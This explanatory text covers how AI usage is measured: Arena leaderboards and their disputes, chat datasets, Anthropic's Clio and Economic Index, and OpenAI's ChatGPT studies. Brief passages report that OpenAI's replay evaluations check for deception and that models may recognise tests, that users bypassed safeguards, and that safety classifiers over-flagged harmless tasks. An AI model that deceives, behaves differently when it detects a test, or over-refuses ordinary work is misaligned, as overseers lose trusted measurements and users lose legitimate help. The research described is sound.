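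Arena has started to look for signs of success other than votes. Agent Arena's scores draw on user actions such as downloading a file, expressing disapproval or asking for another attempt. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, Arena renamed one of its measures "Task Completion" in November 2026. Votes from converted chats, however, record only a preference for A or B, so they have no equivalent of "both are bad".

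### Controlling for length and format

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or better laid out, even if its content is no better. In August 2024 the operators introduced *style control* to separate the two. They added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model:

**P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B + β·z))**

Here z holds the differences in style between the two answers, such as length and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. The coefficients β measure how much each difference sways voters, and the software estimates them together with the models' strengths. If a model wins mainly because its answers are long, β accounts for those wins and the model's estimated strength is lower.

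Length and quality often go together, so style control can subtract credit that an answer deserves, such as when it is longer because it covers a case the other answer missed. The effect of style also varies with the task. In August 2025 the operators found that style worked differently in web search than in ordinary chat, so they left style control off the search leaderboard while they studied the effect.

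Arena uses the same technique for other biases. In the votes from converted chats, people favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when the earlier replies came from the same company. Arena added a term for each bias. All these terms correct the votes but don't affect which prompts people typed.

Style control also doesn't stop a company from training a model to please voters in other ways. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that ranked near the top. The operators then said Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in an interview that tuning a version to reach the top had been "relatively easy" (also excerpted by Willison). The model Meta released had no such tuning and ranked lower.

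### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Meta had also tested many versions privately before that release. Singh and colleagues examined about two million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers, mostly between January 2024 and April 2025. They identified 27 private variants from Meta leading up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Providers could see how each variant scored and publish only the best. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site and began the study because it thought the site was showing one of them too rarely.

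Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the model variants are identical. Each score is the model's true strength plus some random error, and the highest score is likely to have a positive error. Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice, and the two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

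LMArena replied, correctly, that the two scores for the identical model lay within each other's margins of error, but choosing the higher score exploits this kind of error. The margins were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. With errors of that size, the best score among 27 identical variants would be about 20 points too high on average.

The two sides disagree about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent simulated gains, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says this shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

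New votes remove the part that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from choosing the variant that Arena's visitors like best. LMArena considers this kind of choice a benefit, because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But the variant that does best on Arena's prompts may not be the best for other tasks.

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies received far more data than others. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in 34% of battles, while the maximum for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Companies that served their own models could collect every prompt those models received. Companies whose models ran on someone else's servers often had to rely on public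 data or ask for a 20% share.

LMArena said the paper had put the share of open models at 8.8% and that the correct figure was 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, because the paper's figure of 8.9% for fully open-source models excludes open-weight models, which it counts separately. The two groups together make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

More data helps because many prompts are repeated. Among 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, about a fifth of the prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. About 7.3% of the December prompts appeared again word for word in January, so a company that trains on one month's prompts has already seen some of the prompts used to test its models the next month.

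To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. They tested them on Arena-Hard, a benchmark made from Arena prompts, against a small Llama model:

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

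Performance on Arena prompts more than doubled, while general knowledge fell slightly. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't prove that a model would gain as much with human voters. The objection is fair, but the experiment shows that a model can improve a lot on this kind of prompt without improving more widely.

Some of the rules have changed since. In September 2025 the site began marking the scores of anonymously tested models as "preliminary" until they received enough new votes after release. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, says that a public list records every retired model and that at least one model in every battle must be publicly available. Companies can still test several variants in private, withdraw them and receive conversation data from the tests. Singh and colleagues had asked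 for a strict limit on variants and a ban on withdrawing scores.

The operators also have more at stake commercially than they did when Arena was a research project. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

### Open datasets of conversations

Other collections have no ranking attached, and researchers use them mainly to see what people ask. Each attracted its users in a different way.

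| Collection | Where people typed | Size | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | A free chatbot demo and Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 1 million conversations | None |
| WildChat | A free page for using OpenAI's models, 2023–24 | About 1 million conversations | None |
| Arena's 2025 release | Chatbot Arena | 140,000 conversations | A vote |
| Asta Interaction Dataset | Two research tools, 2025 | 258,935 queries | Clicks and a few ratings |

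The team behind Chatbot Arena released LMSYS-Chat-1M in 2023. It contains conversations with 25 models from about 210,000 IP addresses, collected when many visitors came to see what a chatbot could do. Unlike Arena's later releases, it has no votes, so it doesn't directly show which answers people liked.

To build WildChat, Wenting Zhao and colleagues paid for access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and offered it free to anyone who agreed to have their conversations collected and published. This attracted people who wanted a capable model without paying, and it probably put off people with confidential work. People who already had a subscription had little reason to take part.

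The Asta dataset has a much narrower set of users. Asta is a service from the Allen Institute for AI with one tool that finds scientific papers and another that writes a report with citations. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, collected queries from users who opted in between February and August 2025. They used a language model to find and remove queries containing personal information, which made up less than 1% of the total. The release also includes 432,059 clicks and other actions.

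A tool's design seems to affect what people ask for. Queries averaged 37 words in Asta's report-writing tool and 17 in its paper finder, compared with about 5 in Semantic Scholar, an ordinary academic search engine from the same institute. Some people asked Asta to draft whole sections of a paper or to look for gaps in a field. But short keyword queries were still the most common, and even experienced users kept typing them. Haddad and colleagues suggest that these users were still treating Asta as a search engine. If so, tasks can be missing from a log because people use a new tool the way they used an older one.

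Asta has no votes, and users rated fewer than 2% of its reports. Haddad and colleagues instead treat a click through to a paper as a sign of success, because people who clicked were more likely to return. This measure makes sense for the paper finder but is weaker for the report writer, where someone who found a complete answer had no need to click.

### Benchmarks made from real prompts

Raw logs contain many greetings, repeated questions and requests that every good model can handle, so researchers have built benchmarks from the harder prompts.

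Arena-Hard, which Tianle Li and colleagues released in 2024, started with about 200,000 Arena prompts. A program grouped them by topic, and a language model checked each one against seven criteria, including whether it was specific, was complex, required expert knowledge and was close to a real problem. The team then sampled 500 prompts from those that met nearly all the criteria. An AI judge scores a new model by comparing its answers with those of a fixed reference model.

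Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues built WildBench similarly from WildChat. They removed very short or long prompts, non-English prompts, near-duplicates and tasks that several language models had rated easy, and then people reviewed the rest. This left 1,024 tasks from about a million conversations. An AI judge marks each answer using a checklist written for that task.

These filters make it easier to tell strong models apart. According to Singh and colleagues, Arena-Hard's results correlate 98.6% with Arena's own rankings. Its 500 prompts can therefore approximate the rankings from Arena's voters, but they also omit whatever those voters left out.

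Filtering a log can change the proportions of its prompts, but it can't add tasks that the log lacks. In the earlier example, the log held easy A tasks, harder B tasks and no C tasks. A difficulty filter might remove all the A tasks and leave only B tasks. The resulting benchmark would look much more demanding than the log but still contain no C tasks. Similarly, Arena's Expert category keeps the most demanding 5.5% of prompts, but there may be harder tasks that no visitor thought worth typing.

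### Replaying logged prompts on a new model

Companies can also use logged requests to test a model before its release. In December 2025, OpenAI described a method for this called *production evaluations*. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deletes the final reply and has the new model write another. A grading model then checks this reply for unwanted behaviour, such as deception. OpenAI was mainly interested in safety problems, partly because models are less likely to recognise a real conversation as a test. The same procedure could also measure how well a model does the tasks users give it.

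Replay gives both models the same requests, so the comparison isn't distorted when users bring harder tasks to a better model. In the earlier example, the observed success rate fell from 85% to 75% when a new model arrived and users started giving it tasks of kind C. Replaying the new log's 380 tasks on the old model would give about 210 successes (55%), compared with 285 (75%) for the new model. The new model would therefore be 20 percentage points better, despite the lower observed rate.

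This works only if the log is recent enough. Replaying the old log, which has no C tasks, would give both models 85%. A company that tests a new model on last month's requests can therefore miss the model's most important new ability, because users had no reason to ask for something the previous model couldn't do.

Longer conversations are harder to replay faithfully. The user's later messages respond to what the old model wrote, and the user might have asked something else if the new model had been answering from the start. The old model's replies can also affect the new model's performance. LMArena found that Google's Gemini models won less often in later rounds of a conversation, and that the drop was smaller when the previous answer came from another Gemini model. Tasks that involve files or websites are also harder to replay, because the company has to restore those files or websites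 to their state when the user made the request.

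## How AI companies classify private conversations

Visitors to Chatbot Arena agree to let the site publish what they type, but people who use Claude or ChatGPT expect their conversations to stay private. Those conversations often contain names, medical details or an employer's plans. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore use language models to sort the conversations and publish only totals. Both the sorting and the privacy rules discard information, and tasks that few people bring are the most likely to be missing from the published figures.

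An invented conversation illustrates the steps. Ruth, who repairs pipe organs, tells Claude that the 1890s organ at St Mark's Church in her town wheezes on its low notes. She pastes in her inspection notes and asks where the air is escaping. After six replies from Claude, she says she has found a cracked seam in the bellows.

### Clio, step by step

Anthropic built a system named Clio that turns private conversations into a list of named groups, so that analysts don't have to read the conversations themselves (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

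The first step is sampling. For their study of general use, Tamkin and colleagues drew a million conversations at random from Claude.ai's Free and Pro plans between 17 and 24 October 2024, with each conversation equally likely to be chosen. For some other analyses, they sampled Claude's replies and then kept the latest one from each conversation. Under that method, Ruth's six-reply conversation would be about six times as likely to enter the sample as a recipe request with one reply.

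A small Claude model then reads each transcript and answers fixed questions about it, such as what the user wanted and which language she wrote in. The team calls each answer a *facet*. The prompt limits answers to two sentences and forbids names and other proper nouns. Ruth's request might become "to find the source of an air leak in an old pipe organ", with the church and the town left out.

Another model then converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Summaries with similar meanings get similar lists, so a program can measure how close two requests are. Clio groups the summaries with a standard method called k-means, which starts with k central points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its members and repeats. Every summary is put in a group, even if it resembles nothing else in the sample, so Ruth's would probably be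 grouped with summaries about piano tuning and guitar repair.

To name each group, a larger Claude model compares 50 summaries from inside it with 50 similar ones from outside, then writes a name and short description that fit only the first set. Ruth's group might be named "Diagnose and repair musical instruments". Claude then sorts the thousands of small groups into broader ones, so an analyst can start from a few dozen headings and work down to the smaller groups.

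Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Finally, a model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information, including details that could identify a person, small business or village.

### How accurate the sorting is

Tamkin and colleagues checked the individual stages by hand and tested the whole pipeline on artificial conversations whose topics they already knew.

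| What they checked | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 200 real conversations | 96% accurate |
| Assignment to groups | 5,904 assignments in 183 groups | About 97% clearly belonged |
| Whole pipeline, ordinary topics | 19,476 artificial conversations | 94% in the right one of 20 categories |
| Whole pipeline, harmful topics | 19,488 artificial conversations | 84% in the right one of 18 categories |
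| Privacy | 5,000 real conversations | Private information in about 10% of conversations, 1.5% of summaries and no group descriptions |

The 94% is a good result for broad categories, since random guessing would get 5%. But it doesn't show how often Clio would pick the right category out of thousands. Claude also wrote the artificial conversations, each to fit a single topic, whereas real conversations often change topic. Summaries were accurate for 93% of ordinary conversations and 98% of those that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. The main errors came from long conversations, where the summary left out some of the requests.

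Anthropic estimates in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics, but the analysis puts each conversation in only one group. If a user asks Claude for help with a repair and then for a draft invoice in the same conversation, the analysis counts only one of these tasks. Anthropic adds that two runs on the same data produce different groups, so a small difference in size between groups may not be meaningful. It recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is.

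### Assigning a conversation to an O*NET task

The Economic Index uses the tasks in O*NET as fixed categories so that its editions can be compared with each other. O*NET lists nearly 19,000 tasks, too many for a model to handle well in one prompt. For the first edition, in February 2025, Kunal Handa and colleagues therefore arranged the tasks in a tree and had Claude work down it.

To classify Ruth's conversation, Claude would first choose from a few very broad groups of tasks and might pick the one for maintaining and repairing equipment. Within that group, it would choose a narrower one about musical instruments, and then the closest task, such as inspecting instruments to find defects. If Claude instead treated the leak as an engineering problem at the first step, it could choose only engineering tasks in the later steps.

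Each O*NET task belongs to one occupation, so Ruth's conversation would count towards instrument repairers and tuners. Claude doesn't need to know her job, and a church volunteer with the same question would be counted the same way. The Index therefore measures use of AI for an occupation's tasks, which may differ from use by people in that occupation. Separate prompts cover whether the conversation was for work, coursework or personal use, and whether Claude succeeded.

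### What has changed since 2024

The original Clio study included no results on business customers or the API, and the system did not support analysis by location. The Economic Index has since added API traffic, and its January 2026 edition includes figures for countries and US states. Anthropic has renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights".

In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic introduced continuous sampling, which collects a sample of conversations every day. Researchers can therefore also see hourly patterns, such as recipe requests reaching 2.3 times their average rate at 6 p.m.

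The same edition introduced a classifier that sorts conversations by their main output into more than 30 types, such as documents, explanations and apps. It found an output in 93% of chats and sessions in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks. Ruth's conversation would probably count as "guidance". That label describes what Claude produced more directly than an O*NET task does, but it doesn't distinguish advice about organs from advice about sleep.

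### How the ChatGPT study worked

OpenAI's researchers and one outside economist, David Deming of Harvard, used single messages as their unit instead. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled messages sent on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. The sample contained 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, according to the news summary *What ChatGPT Users Want*.

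A language model first removes personal details from each message, and the pipeline separates the message from the user's account. No researcher reads the messages. Using separate prompts, a language model then classifies each message by topic, by whether it is for work, and by whether the user is asking for information, wants something done or is expressing a feeling. With another prompt, it matches the message to a work activity in O*NET.

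A message such as "make it shorter" means little on its own, so the classifier also receives up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation. The pipeline cuts each message to 5,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, which describes Signals, the monthly statistics the company has published since the study. If someone pastes in a long contract and types a question underneath, the classifier may receive only the first pages of the contract, without the question.

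OpenAI classifies work activities using O*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", which are much broader than the tasks in the Economic Index. If Ruth had used ChatGPT, her message might have been classified as diagnosing a problem with equipment. That category is large enough to appear in the results, but it wouldn't show that people ask about pipe organs.

The results also depend on whether conversations or messages are counted. If a day's traffic consists of 20 one-message recipe requests and one coding session of 20 messages, coding makes up about 5% of conversations but half of the messages. The 2025 study sampled conversations first and then messages within them, while Signals samples messages directly. OpenAI says this accounts for some of the differences between the two sets of figures.

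To test the classifiers, OpenAI compared their labels with human judgements on the public WildChat conversations. This avoids reading private messages, but it assumes that a classifier that works on WildChat also works on ChatGPT. Anthropic has found that such an assumption can fail. Some questions that worked well when outside researchers tested them on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, which are less casual and less often creative.

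According to UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, the study leaves out business and education accounts, people under 18 and people who use ChatGPT without logging in. Signals also omits deleted conversations, banned accounts and users who have opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. People with confidential work have more reason to opt out, so their tasks may be underrepresented. The figures in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) now run to September 2026 but still exclude enterprise accounts and Codex, its coding agent. The company says they therefore probably understate business and technical use.

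### Why a rare task can look like an unattempted one

Before a company publishes its figures, a conversation passes through several steps that could remove it or hide its topic.

| Step | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Choosing accounts | Business customers, in the 2024 Clio study and the ChatGPT data |
| Safety filter | Conversations flagged as possible violations, in the Economic Index |
| Sampling | Most conversations, including every example of some rare tasks |
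| Reading the text | Some requests in long conversations, or the part of a message beyond 5,000 characters |
| Choosing one category | Second tasks, and differences between tasks in the same category |
| Minimum sizes | Categories with too few conversations or accounts |
| Rounding | Very small shares |

A category has to meet minimum sizes, called *privacy thresholds*, before the company releases its figures. In the January 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic dropped any figure, such as the number of conversations about a particular task in a particular country, that was based on fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than 5 accounts. Clio's groups of similar requests needed at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts.

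Suppose Claude.ai handled 100 million conversations in the sampled week and 1,000 of them were about inspecting musical instruments. A sample of a million would contain about ten of these, and the task would have less than a one in ten chance of reaching the 15 needed to appear in the results. If it fell short, the published figures would look the same as if nobody had tried it, even though a thousand people could have used Claude for it, successfully or not.

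Breaking the data down by country removes more tasks. If a country accounts for 5,000 of the sampled conversations, a task needs 0.3% of them to reach the minimum of 15. The account rule can also remove a task with many conversations. If Ruth and three colleagues had 200 conversations about organs, their task would still be missing, because they have only four accounts.

Anthropic counted about 3,000 O*NET tasks in January, leaving out about 15,800. If each missing task had 14 conversations, all of them would fall below the threshold for being counted, yet together they would make up about 22% of the sample. The true share is surely much smaller, since many of these tasks are physical work. But an analyst who assumes that no one tried any of the missing tasks with AI could be wrong about thousands of them.

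OpenAI's figures have a similar limit, but it comes from rounding. Signals uses 100,000 messages a month, and OpenAI rounds shares to three decimal places, according to its *Data dictionary*. An activity with 40 of those messages has a share of 0.0004, which rounds to zero.

Anthropic merges some groups that are too small to publish, so a rare task like Ruth's request might still be counted in a larger group about repairs. Its own success rate would remain unknown, however. If Claude did badly on organ repairs and well on bicycle repairs, the combined success rate would mostly reflect the more common bicycle repairs.

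The safety filter can also remove ordinary work. When Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's 2024 safety classifiers with Clio's own ratings, they found that the classifiers often wrongly flagged résumé advice, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters. The classifiers have probably improved since. But if the filter for the Economic Index makes similar mistakes, some harmless tasks will look rarer than they are, and a few may fall below the threshold.

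### Privacy with a mathematical guarantee

Clio's thresholds and prompts make leaks unlikely but do not place a provable limit on them. Tamkin and colleagues say formal guarantees are difficult to apply to free-text descriptions, so they relied on several layers of protection and tested the result. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from Clio's output.

The usual formal guarantee is *differential privacy*. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that only D includes Ruth's conversation. An analysis is differentially private if, for every possible set of results S:

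**P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S)**

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. The number ε limits how much any single conversation can affect the output, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1, Ruth's conversation can make any result at most about 11% more likely. For a count, the analyst adds random noise to meet this limit. Noise that changes the count by a few conversations hardly matters in a category with 5,000, but it can make a category with three look the same as an empty one.

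*Urania* (2025) applies this idea to chat summaries. Like Clio, it groups similar conversations, but a language model writes each group's summary from keywords that several conversations share. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) compares its method with a version of Urania in which the model receives only the chosen keywords and a noisy group size.

Ruth's group might then have the keywords "instrument", "repair" and "sound". "Bellows" would probably not appear, because too few people use the word. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a few people's conversations, so it would make rare tasks harder to find. OpenAI adds this kind of noise to the Signals statistics, where the categories are fixed and broad enough for most figures to remain useful.

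### What outsiders can see

Most outside researchers work from totals that the companies choose to publish. Both companies let anyone download these totals, so a researcher can recalculate shares or combine them with employment data. But she can't add a category, look at a conversation that seems misclassified or find out what fell below a threshold. She can read every conversation in a public collection such as WildChat, but its users are less typical.

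Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes a trial of a third option. Three outside groups wrote their own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per group, drawn from April and May. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. The groups still saw only totals and descriptions, and none of the data came from business or API customers.

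Anthropic could ask for changes only to protect privacy, its confidential information or the accuracy of the research, or to avoid helping people break its rules. It changed or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the conversation groups in each study, mainly those whose descriptions explained how users had bypassed its safeguards. It also withheld all answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading categories.

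Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that more than half of conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly do such tasks themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted.

The Stanford result is a share of conversations, so it doesn't show what share of their consequential tasks people bring to Claude. Someone could use Claude mainly for serious legal questions and still take nine out of ten such questions to a lawyer instead. The result also depends on Claude's judgement of which conversations are consequential. Anthropic warns that Claude will give an answer for every conversation, even when there is little evidence, and that Clio's published accuracy figures apply to topics rather than to such judgements.

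METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, studied sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It had Claude estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, then compared those estimates with how long the tasks actually took with it. Early results suggest that newer models save more time. METR also found that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. The sessions came only from consumer users who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

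Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab studied how users seemed to feel. In its early results, users tended to show a more positive mood when Claude was warm and to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. These are correlations within conversations, so they don't show which side influenced the other.

Before releasing the data, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from it. They identified nobody, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group, which will hide more of the tasks that few users request.

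## Which tasks appear in company logs, and how much the platforms differ

Published task shares would roughly agree if people brought a similar mix of tasks to every AI service. If the shares differ widely, at most one log can match the full mix of tasks people have. Agreement wouldn't prove that the logs were representative, since users of every service may avoid the same tasks.

The tasks in company logs differ widely between platforms. Computing and mathematics made up about a third of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025, while programming made up about 4% of ChatGPT messages between May 2024 and June 2025. Some of the gap comes from how the companies count, but most of it probably comes from who uses each product and what they use it for.

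### How concentrated Claude use is

The ten most common work tasks accounted for 24% of the million Claude.ai conversations in Anthropic's November sample. The other 3,000 or so tasks averaged about 250 conversations each, and many had far fewer. API use was more concentrated, with the top ten tasks making up 32% of records and fixing software errors making up one in ten.

By February 2026, the ten most common tasks had fallen to 19% of Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to programmers moving from chat to Claude Code, which sends its requests through the API. Coursework also fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up and asked about things like sports results and home maintenance.

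Almost all the work tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier samples. Concentration fell because users spread their conversations more evenly over these tasks, not because they brought many new ones.

The top ten tasks' share of API use barely changed, at 33%. Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, and Anthropic labels each one as a separate task. A programmer who asks for one new feature can therefore generate records under several tasks, which makes API use look more varied than what programmers asked for.

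The latest edition of the Economic Index, from June 2026, puts computing and mathematics at roughly 30% of Claude use. Anthropic also sorted chats and Cowork sessions by what Claude produced, and code and technical work made up only about a sixth. Explanations were the most common output, at 17%. The two measures can differ because, for example, when Claude explains a bug, the task is computing but the output is an explanation.

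### How ChatGPT use differs

Three broad topics made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT use in the study by Chatterji and colleagues. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring and health advice, accounted for 28% of messages, writing for another 28% and seeking information for 21%. Programming accounted for 4.2%.

Differences in method don't seem to explain why programming has a smaller share of use on ChatGPT than on Claude. Computing and mathematics peaked at 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025, during the period of the ChatGPT study, so comparing the same dates would widen the gap. O*NET's computing and mathematics group is broader than programming, but ChatGPT's broader category of technical help was also small, at about 5% of messages. The ChatGPT study also counted messages instead of conversations, which would raise programming's share if coding conversations are longer than average.

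A task that makes up a small or falling share of messages may still get heavy use. Technical help fell from nearly 12% of ChatGPT messages to about 5% over a year, but total messages grew nearly sixfold in roughly the same period, so the number of technical messages probably more than doubled.

### Conversations, messages and tokens

Studies of other services use different units again. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analysed conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine. OpenRouter, which passes requests from software to many companies' models, published a study in December 2025 that counted tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can read files, run commands and change software on its own.

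| Service | What counts as one unit | Most common uses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | A conversation | Computing and mathematics (34%) |
| Claude API | A request and its reply | Computing and mathematics (46%) |
| ChatGPT, personal plans | A message | Practical guidance, writing and information (nearly 80%) |
| Bing Copilot | A conversation | Gathering information and writing |
| OpenRouter | A token | Programming |
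| Codex | A request, a user or a token, depending on the question | Software work |

The percentages in this table aren't comparable because they use different units, and the choice of unit can greatly change the result. In Anthropic's June data on work conversations, building an app typically took more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and an explanation took about a fifth as many. If a log held 90 explanations and 10 apps of typical length, apps would make up 10% of conversations but more than 60% of tokens. OpenRouter's figures are shares of tokens, so they give extra weight to long programming jobs.

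Counting messages gives more weight to long conversations, and the length of a conversation depends partly on the product. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

Johnston and colleagues show how much the choice matters within one company. They compare how many people used Codex with how much of the text came from it, among everyone who used ChatGPT or Codex in the 28 days to 11 June 2026:

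| Users | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| People with personal plans | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Staff of outside organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

Even when usage is measured in tokens, Codex's share depends on how it is averaged. Among engineers at outside organisations, Codex produced 88.3% of all tokens, which describes where the work happens. Its average share per engineer, which describes what a typical engineer does, was only 26.8%, because a minority of heavy users generated most of the text.

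### Comparisons that use the same categories

Researchers can test whether platforms differ by applying the same categories to several of them. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had shared through public links on five chatbots. They used the same small language model to sort every user message by topic.

Seeking information accounted for 63.3% of messages on Perplexity, which is built around web search, compared with 42.8% on Grok, 38.3% on Gemini and 34.2% on ChatGPT. Claude had the highest share of technical help, at 17.0%, compared with an average of 12.4% across the five platforms. Yan and colleagues conclude that people treat each chatbot as a specialised tool and bring it the requests they think it handles well. If so, the tasks in each platform's log depend on what its users believe about it.

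Shared conversations are an unusual sample. Information requests made up well over the 21% of ChatGPT use that Chatterji and colleagues found in OpenAI's own records, perhaps because people are more willing to share a useful answer than a personal one. The Claude result also comes from only 946 conversations, so the direction of these differences is more reliable than their size.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) studied ChatGPT alone in *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, using conversations that OpenAI hadn't selected. They paid 1,252 people to share their complete ChatGPT histories, with names and contact details removed. They recruited the participants through Clickworker, a site where people do small online jobs for pay.

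Although this group was unusual, its mix of tasks was fairly close to OpenAI's. Practical guidance made up 28.8% of conversations and seeking information 22.0%, both within a percentage point of OpenAI's figures. Writing made up 21.5%, a lower share than in OpenAI's data. Some of the match may be luck, since one study counted conversations and the other counted messages. Still, these two very different samples of ChatGPT users resemble each other much more than ChatGPT resembles Perplexity.

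Platforms that use the same company's models can still receive different tasks. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) examines Australian conversations in WildChat, which used OpenAI's models. Only 14.7% were practical guidance, about half the share on ChatGPT, while 33.2% were writing and 16.7% self-expression. The focus on Australia may explain some of the difference, as may the age of the conversations, because writing was also about a third of ChatGPT messages in mid-2024. WildChat's free, public page probably also attracted different users than ChatGPT did.

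Pooled logs from several companies would cover more tasks than the logs of any one company. However, an analyst would have to decide how many ChatGPT messages equal one Codex session, and the pool would still lack any task that users avoid on every platform.

### New tools bring new tasks

When a company releases a more capable tool, people start giving it tasks that hardly appeared in earlier logs. To measure this, Johnston and colleagues used a language model to read requests to Codex and estimate how long an experienced person would need for each task without AI. In December 2025, 2.1% of active users with personal plans sent at least one request for a task estimated to take more than eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6% did.

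The figures come from a random 0.1% of personal accounts whose users had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. They measure what people asked Codex to do, not whether it finished the work. The number of Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, so many of the people in the May figure weren't using it in December.

Sending more requests would also raise the share of users with at least one long task, even if the requests were no harder on average. But if every user sent the same number of requests, that number would have had to grow about 14 times larger to raise the share from 2.1% to 25.6% on its own. It's more likely that people were also asking for bigger tasks. The share who sent at least one request for a task of an hour or more doubled over the same months, from 35.4% to 70.2%.

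An analyst with only the December log would have had very few day-long tasks to judge Codex by. These tasks were much like the C tasks in the earlier example, except that people may have started submitting them for several reasons, including better models, more experience and new desktop apps.

An employer's support can affect how much people use a tool as much as the tool itself does. In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff generated almost none of their AI text in Codex. The share reached about 20% by early April, then rose to roughly 75% within a month while the company was running training sessions. At other organisations, Codex produced only 1.9% of the average legal user's tokens in June.

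Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the model's ability mattered, people would use it in similar ways wherever it was available. Their comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and know the product unusually well. But it suggests that legal tasks can be missing from a company's Codex log for reasons largely unrelated to whether Codex could do them.

Price and usage limits also affect which tasks users give each model. Opus is the most capable of Anthropic's three classes of Claude model and the most expensive to run. In February 2026, paying Claude.ai users chose Opus for 55% of computing and mathematics tasks but 45% of educational ones. API customers, who pay for each token, varied their choice with the value of the task about twice as much as Claude.ai users did, where value is measured by the wages of people who normally do the task. If Opus and a cheaper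 model had the same success rate in the log, Opus could still be better, because users gave it harder work.

New features can change the mix of tasks on an existing service too. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that making, finding or analysing images and other media grew to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after the company released a new image model in April 2026. The share was more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

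### Differences between countries

Coursework makes up a larger share of Claude use in poorer countries, while personal use is most common in rich ones. Anthropic suggests that the first people to adopt AI in a country tend to be students or technical workers with a specific need, and that casual users come later. A country's logs would then reflect how far AI has spread there as well as what people need.

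Claude use per person is higher in US states with more computing workers, and this factor alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation between states. The five states with the most use make up half of the US total but only 38% of the working-age population, so a national average gives their residents' tasks extra weight.

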